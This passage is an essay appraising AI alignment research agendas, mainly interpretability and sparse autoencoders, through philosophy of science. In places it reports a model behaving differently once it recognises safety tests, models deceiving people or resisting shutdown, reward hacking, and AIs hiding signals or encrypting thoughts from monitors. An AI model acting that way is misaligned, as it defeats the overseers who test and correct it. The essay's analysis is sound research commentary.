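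Foster and colleagues measured how far a paper departs from what the whole field knows. A scientist who stays with an abandoned theory may repeat her own earlier work while doing work that nobody else is doing, which is a risky choice by the field's standards. These results are therefore not evidence against tenacity.

### What scientists lose by changing direction

To learn what a scientist risks by leaving a programme, we need to compare her new work with her earlier work. Ryan Hill and colleagues (2025) did this in *The Pivot Penalty in Research* for 1.8 million patents and 25.8 million papers published from 1970 to 2015. They compared the journals each paper cites with those its author had cited in the previous three years, and scored the difference from 0 (the same mixture of journals) to 1 (no overlap). They counted a paper as high-impact if it was among the 5 per cent most cited in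 its field and year.

Of the papers with the smallest changes of direction, 7.4 per cent were high-impact, compared with 2.2 per cent of those with the largest. This penalty appeared in nearly every field and at every career stage, and had grown over five decades. It held even when an unexpected event such as the COVID-19 pandemic drew researchers into a new area, which makes it less likely that the penalty arises only because struggling scientists are the ones who change direction.

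Some of the penalty for changing fields may come from how the new field receives outsiders. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) found a penalty even in doctoral admissions, where applicants have little expertise or reputation to lose. A recommendation from someone who had published in the new discipline removed roughly three quarters of this penalty, although the evidence is only suggestive. Admitted applicants who changed discipline were less likely to graduate and no more likely to have exceptional success later.

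The results are mixed. *Become a better you* (2021) compared the early and late papers of individual scientists and found that those who changed direction most also increased their impact most. This does not show that changing direction helped them, because only people who kept publishing have late papers to compare, and scientists whose early work attracted little notice had both more reason to change and more room to improve. Career stage may also matter. *Increasing trend of scientists to switch between topics* found that highly productive scientists changed topics less than others in roughly the first twelve years of their careers, and more than others after that.

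Individual researchers are therefore usually safer staying close to their earlier work. Hill and colleagues' averages cannot show that this holds in a failing programme, because most of the researchers who stayed were working in healthy fields. The closest evidence on this comes from machine learning, where deep neural networks displaced older statistical methods after their striking success in a 2012 image-recognition contest.

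Bao and colleagues followed 5,359 researchers who had published at either of the two leading conferences in the decade before the change. They gave each person's work in a year a persistence score from 0 to 100, based on its similarity to that person's earlier papers. After the change, a persistence score 10 points higher was associated with about 0.3 more papers a year at those conferences, but those papers ranked nearly 2 percentile points lower for citations. Persistence had made no clear difference to citations before the change. Researchers who had been successful earlier were slower to adapt.

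A loss of 2 percentile points is small, and the extra papers partly offset it, so many of these researchers may have had good reasons to stay with what they knew. The study cannot show whether this was the right scientific choice, because citations measure how much colleagues use a paper, and most colleagues had moved to neural networks. Before 2012, the holdouts were the people who kept working on deep neural networks while the mainstream of the field regarded them as impractical.

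## Judging alignment agendas as progressive or degenerating

The leading AI systems now consist largely of deep neural networks. Developers train these networks on examples and feedback rather than writing the rules they follow, and sometimes find afterwards that a network does things they did not want. Alignment researchers try to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces the wider field of AI safety to Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argued that AI far more capable than people could be catastrophic. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* later turned these worries into five technical problems, including reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score in a way its designers did not intend.

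Researchers now pursue many alignment agendas, which are sustained lines of research with their own assumptions and methods. Some researchers try to limit the harm a model could do whatever its goals are, and others study what happens inside it. They disagree about how much of the problem remains. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports the hopeful view that models learn to understand human values from the human writing they train on, though its title denies that the problem is solved.

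No one seems to have published an appraisal of an alignment agenda by Lakatos's criteria. The closest is *The neuroconnectionist research programme* (2022), which applies them to the use of artificial neural networks as models of the brain. It treats that work as having a core and a belt of auxiliary hypotheses, and counts the repeated confirmation of very similar ideas as a sign of degeneration.

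### What can stand in for a novel prediction

Lakatos's tests are about predictions, but many alignment agendas aim to solve a problem rather than explain facts. A method for training honest models is neither true nor false, but anyone who recommends it expects it to work in some situations, and that expectation can be wrong.

Success on a task can reasonably substitute for a confirmed prediction if researchers did not use the task to develop the method and simpler methods do worse on it. The first condition applies Zahar's criterion of novelty to methods. The second replaces Lakatos's demand that a new fact be improbable given existing knowledge. If a simpler method does just as well, the success is no reason to prefer the elaborate one. Improving a method's score on the measure it was designed to optimize corresponds to fitting a theory to known facts.

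Agendas that aim at understanding can also make ordinary predictions. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) gives an example about chatbots that refuse harmful requests. Some researchers claimed that these refusals depend on a single direction in the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing an input. If so, removing that direction should make the model comply. In another test, researchers trained a hidden goal into a model and asked colleagues to discover it without being told what it was. Comparison with simpler methods matters here because the colleagues had access to training data that included some obviously suspicious documents, and a clever text search could reveal much of the goal.

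Alignment researchers can supply the evidence that Zahar's criterion requires if they record their predictions before an experiment. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes such preregistration as one of its norms. It builds on a series of essays in which Nora Ammann discussed what counts as evidence and progress in alignment but did not set norms.

These substitutes rely on results from present models, but alignment researchers mostly worry about systems that do not exist yet. Lakatos's examples lack this weakness, since Newtonians wanted to explain planets they could observe. A lie detector that responds only when a model writes down its intention to lie could pass every current test and still miss a future model that lies without writing this down. An agenda can therefore be progressive by its results on present models and still fail at its purpose. Agendas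 that mainly try to define basic concepts, such as what it is for a system to have a goal, may have no task to test at all.

### What "pre-paradigmatic" means

People often call alignment research "pre-paradigmatic". Dovetail's *Pre-paradigmatic* explains that researchers generally agree on a cluster of problems but have no agreed set of concepts, theories and methods for making progress on them.

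As a description, this resembles Kuhn's picture of the study of light before Newton. His account implies that the schools in such a field will struggle to build on much of one another's work. It also implies that the field as a whole cannot have a crisis in his sense, because its members share no expectations that an anomaly could upset.

The prefix in "pre-paradigmatic" suggests that a paradigm will come, but Kuhn doesn't support this. He drew his examples from sciences that did acquire paradigms, so they cannot show how often fields without a paradigm acquire one. He also doesn't support trying to create a paradigm by negotiating definitions. In *Structure* he wrote that a paradigm gains its status by being better than its competitors at solving a few problems that practitioners regard as acute. Nothing in his account excuses an agenda's failed predictions on the grounds that the field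 is young.

The label also depends on which community one considers. Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by the computations inside it. In *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic*, Sharkey (2025) argues that this subfield has had a paradigm from the start, because it took nearly all its concepts, methods and standards from computational neuroscience and connectionism, an older approach that models thought with networks of simple units. For instance, disabling part of a network to see what changes resembles experiments in which neuroscientists cool or burn part of a brain. He concedes that someone who views the same work as a branch of machine learning could validly call it pre-paradigmatic.

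An earlier post, *Mech interp lacks good paradigms*, rates the subfield's leading ideas by how well evidence supports them, how widely they apply and how much further work they make possible. One of these ideas is that networks represent concepts as directions in their activations. The post gives it two out of five for further work, because people mostly invoke it after finding such a direction and can rarely use it to predict one. This criticism is close to Lakatos's complaint about degenerating programmes, and readers can assess it without deciding whether the subfield has a paradigm.

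### Features, circuits and sparse autoencoders

Ambitious mechanistic interpretability aims to reverse-engineer whole networks. It makes a good test case because its members have published both predictions and failures. Olah and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, based this work on three claims:

- Neural networks contain meaningful features, such as a curve or the presence of a dog's head in a picture.
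- Interpretable circuits, made of the connections between features, carry out the network's computations.
- Similar features and circuits appear in different networks.

These claims are a natural candidate for the hard core. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) defines the subfield as the search for causal and falsifiable explanations of what happens inside a network, which suggests another way to state the core. This definition describes a kind of explanation but leaves open whether features are the right units for it.

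Researchers had hoped to match features to single neurons, the network's basic units. But many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. According to the superposition hypothesis, this happens because a network represents more features than it has neurons. It can do so because most features are absent from most inputs. In Lakatos's terms, the hypothesis changed the protective belt by redefining features as directions that involve many neurons, while keeping the claim that features exist.

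The change implied that researchers might recover the features with a suitable method, and from 2022 they tried to do so with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that rewrites another network's activations as a combination of a few items from a long list. If x is the list of activations, the basic version computes

f = ReLU(Wx + b) and x̂ = Vf + c.

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The list f is much longer than x, and each entry is supposed to measure how strongly one feature is present. Training adjusts W, V, b and c to make

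|x − x̂|² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ)

as small as possible. The squared term penalizes errors in reconstructing x. The other term penalizes the use of many features, and λ sets the balance between them. An autoencoder might, for example, describe 1,000 activations with a list of 16,000 possible features, of which only about 50 are above zero for any given word.

Early results made the change to the protective belt look progressive by Lakatos's tests, since it had led researchers to expect interpretable directions and they found many. Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far*, for example, mentions a feature for "God" in an AI with only 512 neurons. *Mech interp lacks good paradigms* offers a rival explanation, which is that an autoencoder may simply be sorting the data into clusters. If a network described animals by leg length and tail length, an autoencoder could find one feature for each species.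 People would find these features easy to interpret, even though the network was using two measurements.

Anomalies accumulated. Sharkey lists several, including the lack of any satisfactory definition of a feature. Small autoencoders miss some features, while larger autoencoders split a feature into narrower ones, so nobody knows which size gives the network's real units. Autoencoders also tended to underestimate how strongly features were present, and several groups designed new versions to correct this. The new versions reconstructed x better, but that alone is no more impressive than adjusting a theory to fit a known anomaly.

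### Google DeepMind's change of course

Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. Its members later wrote that they had learned little in the first six months about whether the method could make activations interpretable in general. They could measure reconstruction error, but did not know how small it had to be or what a given improvement meant.

The team learned more from a prediction that could fail. They expected a classifier built from a few interpretable features to be more robust, and so to generalize better to data unlike its training examples. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025) tested this by comparing such classifiers with linear probes at detecting harmful intent in people's requests to a chatbot. The linear probes, which take a weighted sum of the original activations, did better and took little compute. Nanda and colleagues say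 that the prediction "by and large seems to have been false", and that results on making models forget information were similarly poor. As a partial exception, they mention that autoencoders seemed better for detecting personal information, though not when the data were only in English.

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found much the same in a wider study of probes. Autoencoders at first seemed good at other tasks too, such as spotting poor-quality data, but simple methods achieved similar results. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the same researchers say that promising results repeatedly misled them, then disappeared when they looked for a stronger baseline. They also say they "really wanted SAEs to win", which makes bias against the method unlikely. The two studies are not fully independent, since Senthooran Rajamanoharan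 and Neel Nanda worked on both.

The failed prediction has the structure Duhem described. Let H be the claim that networks contain meaningful features, S the assumption that sparse autoencoders find them, and R the assumption that classifiers built from such features generalize better.

If H, S and R are all true, then the new classifiers generalize better. They mostly do not, so at least one of H, S and R is false.

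The team mostly blamed S. It stopped giving priority to basic research on autoencoders but still believed that networks have some legible structure, along with a long tail of messy rules of thumb that also affect performance. A supporter of autoencoders could blame R instead, since a classifier might use real features and still fail on unfamiliar data.

On 1 December 2025 the team announced a broader change, from reverse-engineering networks to what it called pragmatic interpretability. Researchers would choose a problem that matters for the safety of future AI, measure progress by a related task on current models, and try the simplest methods first, including ones that do not look inside the model. Robert Wiblin had already reported Nanda's view that the most ambitious vision of the subfield was probably dead, in his introduction to an interview with Nanda recorded in July.

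Nanda and colleagues gave two kinds of reason. First, models had become more capable and now showed behaviour worth studying directly, such as recognizing that someone is testing them. Second, ambitious work had made disappointing progress. The reconstruction errors showed no sign of going away. When a researcher disables one part of a network, other parts often compensate, so experiments give misleading results about what each part does. Current models also produce long chains of reasoning and use external tools, which makes their behaviour much harder to trace.

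The team nevertheless credits interpretability with useful partial successes. Researchers have found unexpected things inside models, such as planning ahead and representations of whether the model knows facts about a particular person or thing. They have extracted a hidden goal, identified some of the changes that additional training made to a model, and helped explain why real models sometimes deceive people or resist shutdown. Sparse autoencoders or closely related methods contributed to several of these discoveries. The team concluded that sparse autoencoders are a powerful tool for finding things nobody was looking for, but not useful enough to justify how much the field had invested in them.

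Its leading example comes from Anthropic's testing of its model Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model did not behave badly in any of the company's existing alignment tests, apparently because it had become much better at noticing that they were tests. Jack Lindsey's team subtracted a direction associated with this awareness from the model's activations, and the rate of bad behaviour rose to about 8 per cent. The subtraction might have caused some of the bad behaviour, although Nanda and colleagues doubt it. The direction that worked best came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did not improve on it.

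The team also recommends a time limit of the kind Feyerabend asked Lakatos for. It advises researchers who are following their curiosity to stop after a period fixed in advance, look for a task that confirms what they have found, and move on if they cannot find one. The team aims for two weeks, which it calls aggressive, and says the ideal length will vary. A time limit is easier to defend for a single project than for a programme, because researchers who abandon a project after a few weeks lose little work.

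### Gao's evidence of progress

Four days later Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, gave a different account of the field's record in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (Gao, 2025). He compares a circuit published in 2022 with circuits his own group had found recently. The 2022 circuit explained a simple behaviour with over two dozen attention heads, the components that move information between words. Each head has 64 channels, so the circuit had more than 1,500, and it left out the network's other main type of component. Gao's group explained behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, a reduction by a factor of about 250. He says a person can often understand such a circuit fully in a day.

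The newer circuits also passed a slightly harder test. To check that a circuit is sufficient for a behaviour, researchers replace everything outside it with average values and see whether the behaviour persists. The 2022 study averaged over examples of the task, so the averages could carry some information about it. Gao's group averaged over the whole range of text the model had trained on.

Gao cautions that his group trained new models to be easier to interpret, whereas the 2022 study explained an existing one. He guesses that researchers will be able to extend the techniques to existing models. He adds that every technique still scores exactly zero on the strictest measures of understanding, so researchers have to use weaker ones. One stricter test is causal scrubbing, in which researchers replace a model's activations with those from other inputs that their explanation treats as equivalent.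 Gao also says that even in the new models, randomly chosen components are much harder to interpret than those in the circuits his group isolated.

Zahar's criterion helps identify which part of this result is novel. The group used training that encouraged sparse circuits, so the circuits' small size is partly a product of the method. That people could understand the circuits, and that they worked without the rest of the network, is more impressive because the training didn't guarantee either. Lakatos required new work to keep what its predecessor got right, and the newer work doesn't quite do this, since it explains models made for the purpose instead of an existing model. Extending the technique to an existing model would remove this objection.

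Gao's agenda has a strong positive heuristic. He wants to understand a very small language model completely, use what he learns to understand a larger one, and make his measures stricter along the way. This resembles Newton's progress from a model with one point-like planet to a model with several bulging ones, and Lakatos would have let Gao set aside a score of zero while he had such a plan. *Methodological Reflections on the MOND/Dark Matter Debate* (2023) also emphasizes the positive heuristic in a dispute about gravity, arguing that Lakatos considered a weak one a bad sign for a programme. Researchers working on autoencoders had a plan too, but reducing reconstruction error gave them little idea of what they would be able to do next.

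### The verdict depends on the hard core

DeepMind's team and Gao disagree more about what to do next than about these results. Whether the results make the programme progressive depends on which assumption we take as its hard core.

| Hard core | Evidence from DeepMind's account | Evidence from Gao's account | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Networks contain some meaningful features and circuits that people can find | Unexpected representations; a direction for awareness of tests | Small circuits that work without the rest of the network | Progressive |
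| Sparse autoencoders find the units with which networks compute | Some discoveries, but a failed prediction and persistent errors | None, since the small circuits do not depend on autoencoders | Mostly degenerating |
| People can fully understand a whole network | Little progress and several obstacles | Progress on small parts, with zero on the strictest measures | No confirmed prediction about a whole network |

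The last description is an aim. It yields no prediction that observations could confirm before somebody achieves it, so on Lakatos's definition the programme would count as degenerating however well it was going. *Stagnant Lakatosian Research Programmes* (2024) considers "stagnant" as a further category, and notes that a programme's state usually becomes clear only afterwards. "Stagnant" may suit full understanding better than "degenerating", since DeepMind's team says it cannot rule out that more time and investment would be enough.

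A supporter could protect the programme by moving up the table, from full understanding to the weaker claim that networks contain some features. Lakatos's tests count against this move if its only purpose is to escape failure, because the weaker claim predicts less. It is fairest to hold people to what they wrote at the time. Olah and colleagues' three claims of 2020 are closest to the top row, although much of the subfield's appeal came from the hope of full understanding in the bottom row.

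A commenter on Gao's post raised the same difficulty about the word "ambitious". If the word means that a person can answer any question about a network, the goal looks unattainable, because the network contains more detail than anyone could hold in mind. If it only means more reliable explanations than other methods give, it is unclear how the work differs from pragmatic interpretability. The commenter still wanted most of this work to continue.

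The pragmatic approach offers no alternative account of how networks compute, so it isn't a rival programme in Lakatos's sense, and his conditions for replacing a programme don't apply. DeepMind's change is best understood as a decision about which research to pursue. The team described ambitious reverse-engineering as "one bet among several" and argued that an additional researcher would usually do more good elsewhere.

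Sharkey does propose something closer to a rival. In a method called parameter decomposition, researchers divide a network's parameters, the numbers fixed by training, into components that add up to the original:

θ = P₁ + P₂ + … + Pₖ.

Each component should be simple, and the network should need only a few of them for any one input. Sharkey takes these mechanisms to be more fundamental than features. He argues that requiring the components to add up to θ should prevent the endless splitting seen in autoencoders. But he and his colleagues designed the method mainly to solve the known anomalies, so by Zahar's criterion solving them would not count as novel. He also says the method was not yet robust or scalable enough to show that it solves them in practice. The researcher Adam Shai replied that one could rewrite much of the argument with activations in place of parameters. If he is right,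 the method is another change to the protective belt, and Musgrave's worry about where one programme ends applies here too.

*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) offers a way to judge such changes without requiring agreement about the hard core. The test is whether an explanation is hard to vary, so that adding a patch, or "epicycle", lowers its success with new data once we allow for the extra complexity. An explanation that people can patch to fit any result does badly, whichever programme it belongs to.

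Researchers still disagree about which test to use. Nanda and colleagues at DeepMind want to judge ambitious work by how much it helps with practical tasks. *The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a later critique, objects that understanding and successful intervention are separate measures, and that intervention tends to displace understanding. On this view, interpretability methods need extra resources and must still compete with methods that never look inside the model, so the work that survives may not be the work that produced understanding. The objection is fair against a test of usefulness alone, but weaker against what Nanda and colleagues recommend, because they also accept any falsifiable prediction about what a model will do, as long as understanding the phenomenon serves the larger goal.

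Ambitious work continued in January 2026, when the post *AlgZoo* presented models with fewer than 1,500 parameters that remained uninterpreted. Even very small networks, then, can be hard to understand. The most informative result for Gao's agenda would be a circuit of similar size and clarity in a model not trained to be interpretable.

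## The case for alignment researchers who stay with unfashionable agendas

Leo Gao still wants researchers to understand neural networks completely, an aim that Google DeepMind's interpretability team has given up. He concedes in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* that this may be impossible, but he thinks research is about making big bets with big payoffs. Some of the people who replied to him doubted that he could succeed and still wanted his kind of work to continue. Their reasons, combined with similar remarks by other alignment researchers, amount to an argument for holdouts:

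1. Nobody knows which alignment agenda will work.
2. Researchers cluster on a few agendas, partly for reasons that have nothing to do with merit.
3. An agenda that everyone has left is costly to restart.
4. The field therefore does better if some researchers stay with agendas that most others have left.

This argument is a reconstruction, since different people hold different parts of it. The first premise is the least controversial. Even Nanda and colleagues at DeepMind think some of the field should do curiosity-driven basic research, though they disagree among themselves about how much.

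One of Gao's readers gave a more specific reason to hedge. Many practical safety methods find a signal of bad behaviour and then optimize against it, which may teach a model to hide the signal instead of behaving better. Another reader added that, in the worst case, an AI might encrypt its thoughts. If they are right, these methods share a weakness, and using ten of them may protect us little better than using one. The first reader thought a full understanding of networks might be harder to evade.

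John Wentworth, who works on a theory of how minds form concepts, made the fullest case for the second premise in *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024). He compares most alignment researchers to a drunk who looks for his keys under a streetlight because that is where he can see. He imagines two newcomers, Alice and Bob, who choose different problems. Alice spends a few months looking for a way to find out what an AI knows but does not report. She learns why the problem is hard, realizes that she is getting nowhere, and moves to governance. Bob works on debate, in which AI systems argue against each other to help a human judge. He gets small but tangible results, so he carries on and funders keep supporting him, even though it is hard to measure whether his work makes a catastrophe less likely.

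Wentworth thinks this kind of selection, repeated across a field, leaves most people working on the easier problems. He adds that newcomers tend to flinch from a hard problem within seconds of seeing it and justify it afterwards. He also imagines the head of an AI company who consults two safety thinkers and adopts the view easier to reconcile with racing ahead.

Wentworth assumes that most of the field has clustered on easy problems, and refers sceptics to other posts. He also acknowledges that, under his selection model, the easy problems might be the right ones to work on. His post therefore explains how researchers could cluster for bad reasons, but doesn't show that they have. In 2022, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had made the related complaint that most research plans he knew of did not address what he considered the hard parts of alignment.

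The third premise has the least support. In a reply to DeepMind's announcement, one researcher recalled that a few people had once hoped for a fundamental science of intelligence, and worried that the next generation would give up on it without knowing what they were giving up. Wentworth's view that the hardest problems require years of technical study also suggests that a field could not quickly replace the people it lost. But neither of them measured how hard it is to restart an agenda. Papers and code survive when people leave, so the field probably loses mostly their unpublished knowledge of what they tried and why it failed. How much that matters may vary greatly between agendas.

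Someone can accept the first two premises without wanting holdouts. The company AE Studio runs a programme it calls the "neglected approaches" approach. According to Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), AE Studio's staff look for good ideas that others have overlooked, work with theorists who could use engineers, and build prototypes. They particularly want methods with a "negative alignment tax", which make a system more capable as well as safer. This is closer to proliferation than to tenacity, because a group that tries many ideas does not have to stay with any of them.

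### Where the researchers are

Arb Research also estimated how many people work on many of the agendas it reviewed, in full-time equivalents.

| Agenda | Estimated researchers |
|---|---|
| Iterative alignment (adjusting models by optimizing their outputs) | more than 500 |
| Reverse-engineering networks | 100–200 |
| Sparse autoencoders and similar methods | 50–100 |
| Pragmatic interpretability | 30–60 |
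| AE Studio's neglected approaches | 15 |
| Natural abstractions (a theory of how systems form concepts) | 1–10 |
| Brain-like AI safety (learning from human social instincts) | 1–5 |
| The learning-theoretic agenda (a mathematical theory of agents and of what it means for two of them to be aligned) | 3 |

Arb Research's estimates for the eight theoretical agendas it gives figures for total between 14 and 73 people, so they do show clustering, but they are rough. Arb Research spent only about two hours on each entry, used only public information, and allowed the same person to appear under several agendas. It also says it mostly captured work that researchers could already write up as papers, so it would tend to miss someone who thinks about a problem for years before publishing, as a holdout might.

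The clustering looks stronger or weaker depending mainly on who counts as an alignment researcher. The 500 people in the first row come from the teams that most large AI companies employ to refine their models after initial training. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025) estimated that the whole technical field had about 600 people, although one reader thought this a significant underestimate. That estimate probably leaves out most of the company teams. Without them, reverse-engineering is one of the largest agendas, with about three times as many people as pragmatic interpretability.

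Gao is therefore not strictly a holdout, at least on these figures, which cover the year before DeepMind's announcement. Researchers had not abandoned sparse autoencoders either, although DeepMind's team had stopped giving them priority. Arb Research lists 44 publications on them and similar methods for that year, more than for any other interpretability agenda.

Agent foundations is a better example of an agenda with holdouts. Its researchers try to define basic notions like agency and optimization precisely enough to reason about very powerful systems. The researcher who worried about the next generation said that many of the older people who had hoped for such a science had given up, but Arb Research still names eight people working on it and lists ten publications or posts. Many of the other small agendas may never have had more than a few researchers. Those researchers are pioneers more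 than holdouts, so the argument about restarting an agenda does not apply to them.

The figures also complicate the claim that the field avoids hard cases. Arb Research classifies both reverse-engineering and control as aimed at the worst case, in which models seek power and deceive people skilfully. Control researchers look for ways to get useful work from an AI even if it is trying to subvert its safeguards. Since many researchers are at least aiming at the worst case, Wentworth's complaint must be that their work would fail in it.

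### Is agreement evidence of merit?

Researchers may have converged on the popular agendas because those agendas work better. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) suggests, as an intuition, that more capable models have also been more aligned on several measures, including how well they follow their developers' written specifications. It adds that the improvement has not kept up with the higher stakes and that problems such as adversarial robustness remain. If this is right, iterative alignment deserves many researchers, but the unsolved problems are a reason not to give it nearly all of them.

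The weight agreement deserves depends on how people reached it. Arb Research quotes Abram Demski, a theorist who had watched his colleagues drift apart for a decade and then felt one spring that their separate explorations had led them to "a shared space". Such agreement is fairly good evidence because the researchers had followed different routes. Agreement is much weaker evidence when researchers copy one another or depend on the same funders. Most of the AI industry pays for iterative alignment, presumably in part because it makes products more useful. The size of that agenda therefore reflects commercial demand as well as how likely it is to work on much more powerful systems.

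An agenda that people are now leaving may also have owed its earlier popularity to fashion. A longtime critic of mechanistic interpretability replied to DeepMind that the approach had been dominant for years in a community that worshipped genius, and that the disappointing outcome was foreseeable. If he is right, the people who left were correcting an earlier mistake. Researchers therefore cannot conclude from their colleagues' departures alone that an agenda has become undervalued.

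Wentworth and Nanda's team at DeepMind also disagree about which way researchers drift. Wentworth thinks they drift towards problems that give quick results. Nanda and colleagues expect the field to have too much basic science, because many researchers find it the most appealing work. They also think researchers more often persist too long than give up too soon. Sparse autoencoders could fit both accounts, since the method was intellectually attractive and gave people plenty to publish. The two accounts lead to opposite advice for newcomers to the field. Someone could test them by following a group of newcomers for several years and recording which problems they leave and why.

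### Scarce talent and variety for its own sake

Wentworth thinks only people with roughly the skill of a physics postdoc can make progress on the hardest problems. He blames the field's recruitment, which he says has relied heavily on effective altruism student clubs and brought in fairly typical science and engineering undergraduates. He would rather recruit physicists and have them form a mostly separate community.

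This makes his post a weaker defence of holdouts than it first appears. Scarce talent is a reason to value the few people who can make progress on a neglected problem, but it also means most people who stay with one will achieve little. In his own story, Alice was right to conclude that she was making no progress. The argument supports people who can see how to approach the problem, and they would probably also be unusually productive elsewhere.

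A separate community would protect its members from the pressure to work on something easier, but it might also cut them off from good criticism. In Zollman's simulations, less communication helped doctors mainly when the treatments were very hard to tell apart.

Funders who pay for variety for its own sake may get a collection of poor projects, because it is easier for a project to be unusual than promising. One of Gao's readers objected to the argument that people should pursue something that is probably impossible because it would be wonderful to have. A large potential benefit justifies pursuing an agenda only when someone has also considered the chance of success, since otherwise researchers could defend any agenda by promising a large enough benefit.

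Some neglected work could also do harm. In the discussion of DeepMind's post, one person pointed out that curiosity about intelligence had driven much of the progress in AI that now worries people. A better theory of how minds work might help developers build more powerful systems before anyone knows how to align them. Kitcher's chemists did not face this problem, because working on one method did not make it more dangerous for the other to fail.

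### Kitcher's conditions applied to alignment

Kitcher's condition for dividing a community was that ln(p₁/p₂) is less than kN. Nobody has estimated these quantities for alignment, so the numbers below only illustrate how the argument depends on them.

Suppose there are 600 researchers (N), and an agenda needs 200 people to reach about 63 per cent of its maximum chance of success. Then k, which measures how quickly that chance rises as people join, is 0.005, and kN is 3. The weaker agenda should have some researchers if its maximum chance is more than about a twentieth of the better one's. If the better agenda's maximum is 30 per cent and everyone joins it, the community has a 28.5 per cent chance of success.

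| Weaker agenda's maximum chance | People it should have | Community's chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 231 | 35.5% |
| 3% | 70 | 28.8% |
| 1% | 0 | 28.5% |

The second row is a poor advertisement for holdouts, since seventy people add only about 0.3 percentage points.

Alignment researchers disagree so much about the prospects of different agendas that it is hard to know which row applies. Suppose 95 per cent of equally credible experts give a popular agenda a maximum of 30 per cent and a neglected one 1 per cent, and the other 5 per cent reverse these figures. The averages are 28.55 and 2.45 per cent. A funder who used the majority's figures would put nobody on the neglected agenda, but one who used the averages would put about 54 people on it. In this model, a small minority's estimates can therefore justify a modest number of holdouts if its members are as credible as everyone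 else. The model does not show that any actual minority meets that condition.

The model's assumption that only one method can succeed is too strong for alignment, because developers can combine several safety methods in one system. But the agendas partly depend on different assumptions about how hard the problem is. Arb Research summarizes the case for iterative alignment as assuming, among other things, that AI systems develop smoothly and that models cannot easily deceive people without practice. An agenda designed for the worst case matters most if these assumptions are false. Agendas designed for different possibilities are less likely to succeed in the same circumstances, so the field gains more from having both.

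How much one more researcher adds depends on the agenda. A single researcher who stays could be worth having in the learning-theoretic agenda, where one more theorist would increase the staff by a third, but probably not in research that requires training many models. Two large teams with different tastes can provide variety there. One of Gao's readers was pleased that OpenAI and DeepMind were pursuing complementary approaches, as long as both kept publishing their results.

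### Agendas that may pay off too late

Kitcher assumed that the methods' relative chances of success are the same over any period. Under that assumption, a deadline might reduce every agenda's chance of success, but it would not change how the community should divide its researchers among them. We should probably drop the assumption for alignment and let a deadline affect the division, because some agendas aim to help with the next generation of models while others may need a decade or more.

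Arb Research collected company leaders' stated dates for the full automation of AI research. The earliest was mid-2027, while another company's range ran from 2028 to 2035. These are forecasts by people with an interest in the subject, and nobody knows how soon after such a date alignment research would come too late. If there is a fixed chance d each year that time runs out, an agenda that needs n years finishes in time with probability

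(1 − d)ⁿ.

| Chance each year that time runs out | Two-year agenda finishes in time | Ten-year agenda finishes in time |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 81% | 35% |
| 20% | 64% | 11% |
| 30% | 49% | 3% |

At 20 per cent a year, the deadline cuts the ten-year agenda's prospects relative to the two-year one's to about a sixth. In the earlier example with 600 people, the slow agenda would then deserve researchers only if it were at least 30 per cent as promising as the fast one before allowing for the deadline. Without the deadline, 5 per cent would be enough.

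In reply to DeepMind's post, one researcher objected to this kind of planning, arguing that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world, and that considering only work that produces results within ten years discourages important discoveries. This is a good reason to distrust detailed forecasts of what basic research will achieve, but alignment researchers face a deadline that Newton and Darwin did not. The best argument for slow agendas is that this deadline is uncertain. If there turns out to be more time than people expect, slow agendas may be what the field needs most.

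### What automated research would change

Another of Gao's readers thought an interpretability agenda should count as promising if it could produce useful results in ten years, perhaps with much help from AI systems. If that help let researchers finish ten years' work in two, their chance of finishing in time would rise from 11 to 64 per cent, assuming a 20 per cent chance each year that time runs out. This requires AI systems to become capable enough to do the research before they become so dangerous that it comes too late.

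Wentworth is suspicious of this hope. One rationalization he lists for working on easier problems is that near-term AI systems will solve the harder ones. Gao's reader used a similar idea to defend a difficult agenda. So the prospect of automated research doesn't settle whether to stay with such an agenda. It matters more which agendas AI labour would help and what work people would still have to do.

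The rest of this is inference. AI labour would in effect enlarge a field, and a larger field can spare more effort for weaker agendas. It would probably help most where results are easy to check. Gao's agenda might benefit, because he wants to measure whether an explanation of a network is good enough to replace part of the network. Mathematical agendas might benefit too, since computers can check proofs. Computers cannot so easily check whether a definition of "agent" or "aligned" captures what people care about, and much of the difficulty in agent foundations may lie there.

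Automated researchers might also cluster, because thousands of copies of one model could share preferences about what to work on and have the same blind spots. Arb Research lists *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, by Shashwat Goel and colleagues, as a critique of having AI systems supervise stronger ones. Managers could partly correct for clustering by assigning different copies to different agendas, which is harder to do with people. Arb Research quotes Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, as saying of his staff, "I very rarely get to have anybody work on anything." Kitcher wanted laboratory directors who could move groups of scientists, and automated labour might give them that power.

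Abundant AI labour would weaken the third premise of the argument for holdouts. If AI systems could read an abandoned agenda's papers, repeat its experiments and train new people, the field would have less need for someone to keep the agenda alive in the meantime. Holdouts would then be most useful for their judgment, because they could explain what would count as a solution and notice when an automated researcher had solved an easier problem instead. This would be especially valuable if people did not yet trust the AI systems, which might produce convincing but wrong answers. A holdout who had never written down what a solution should look like would be much less help.

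### What a holdout owes colleagues

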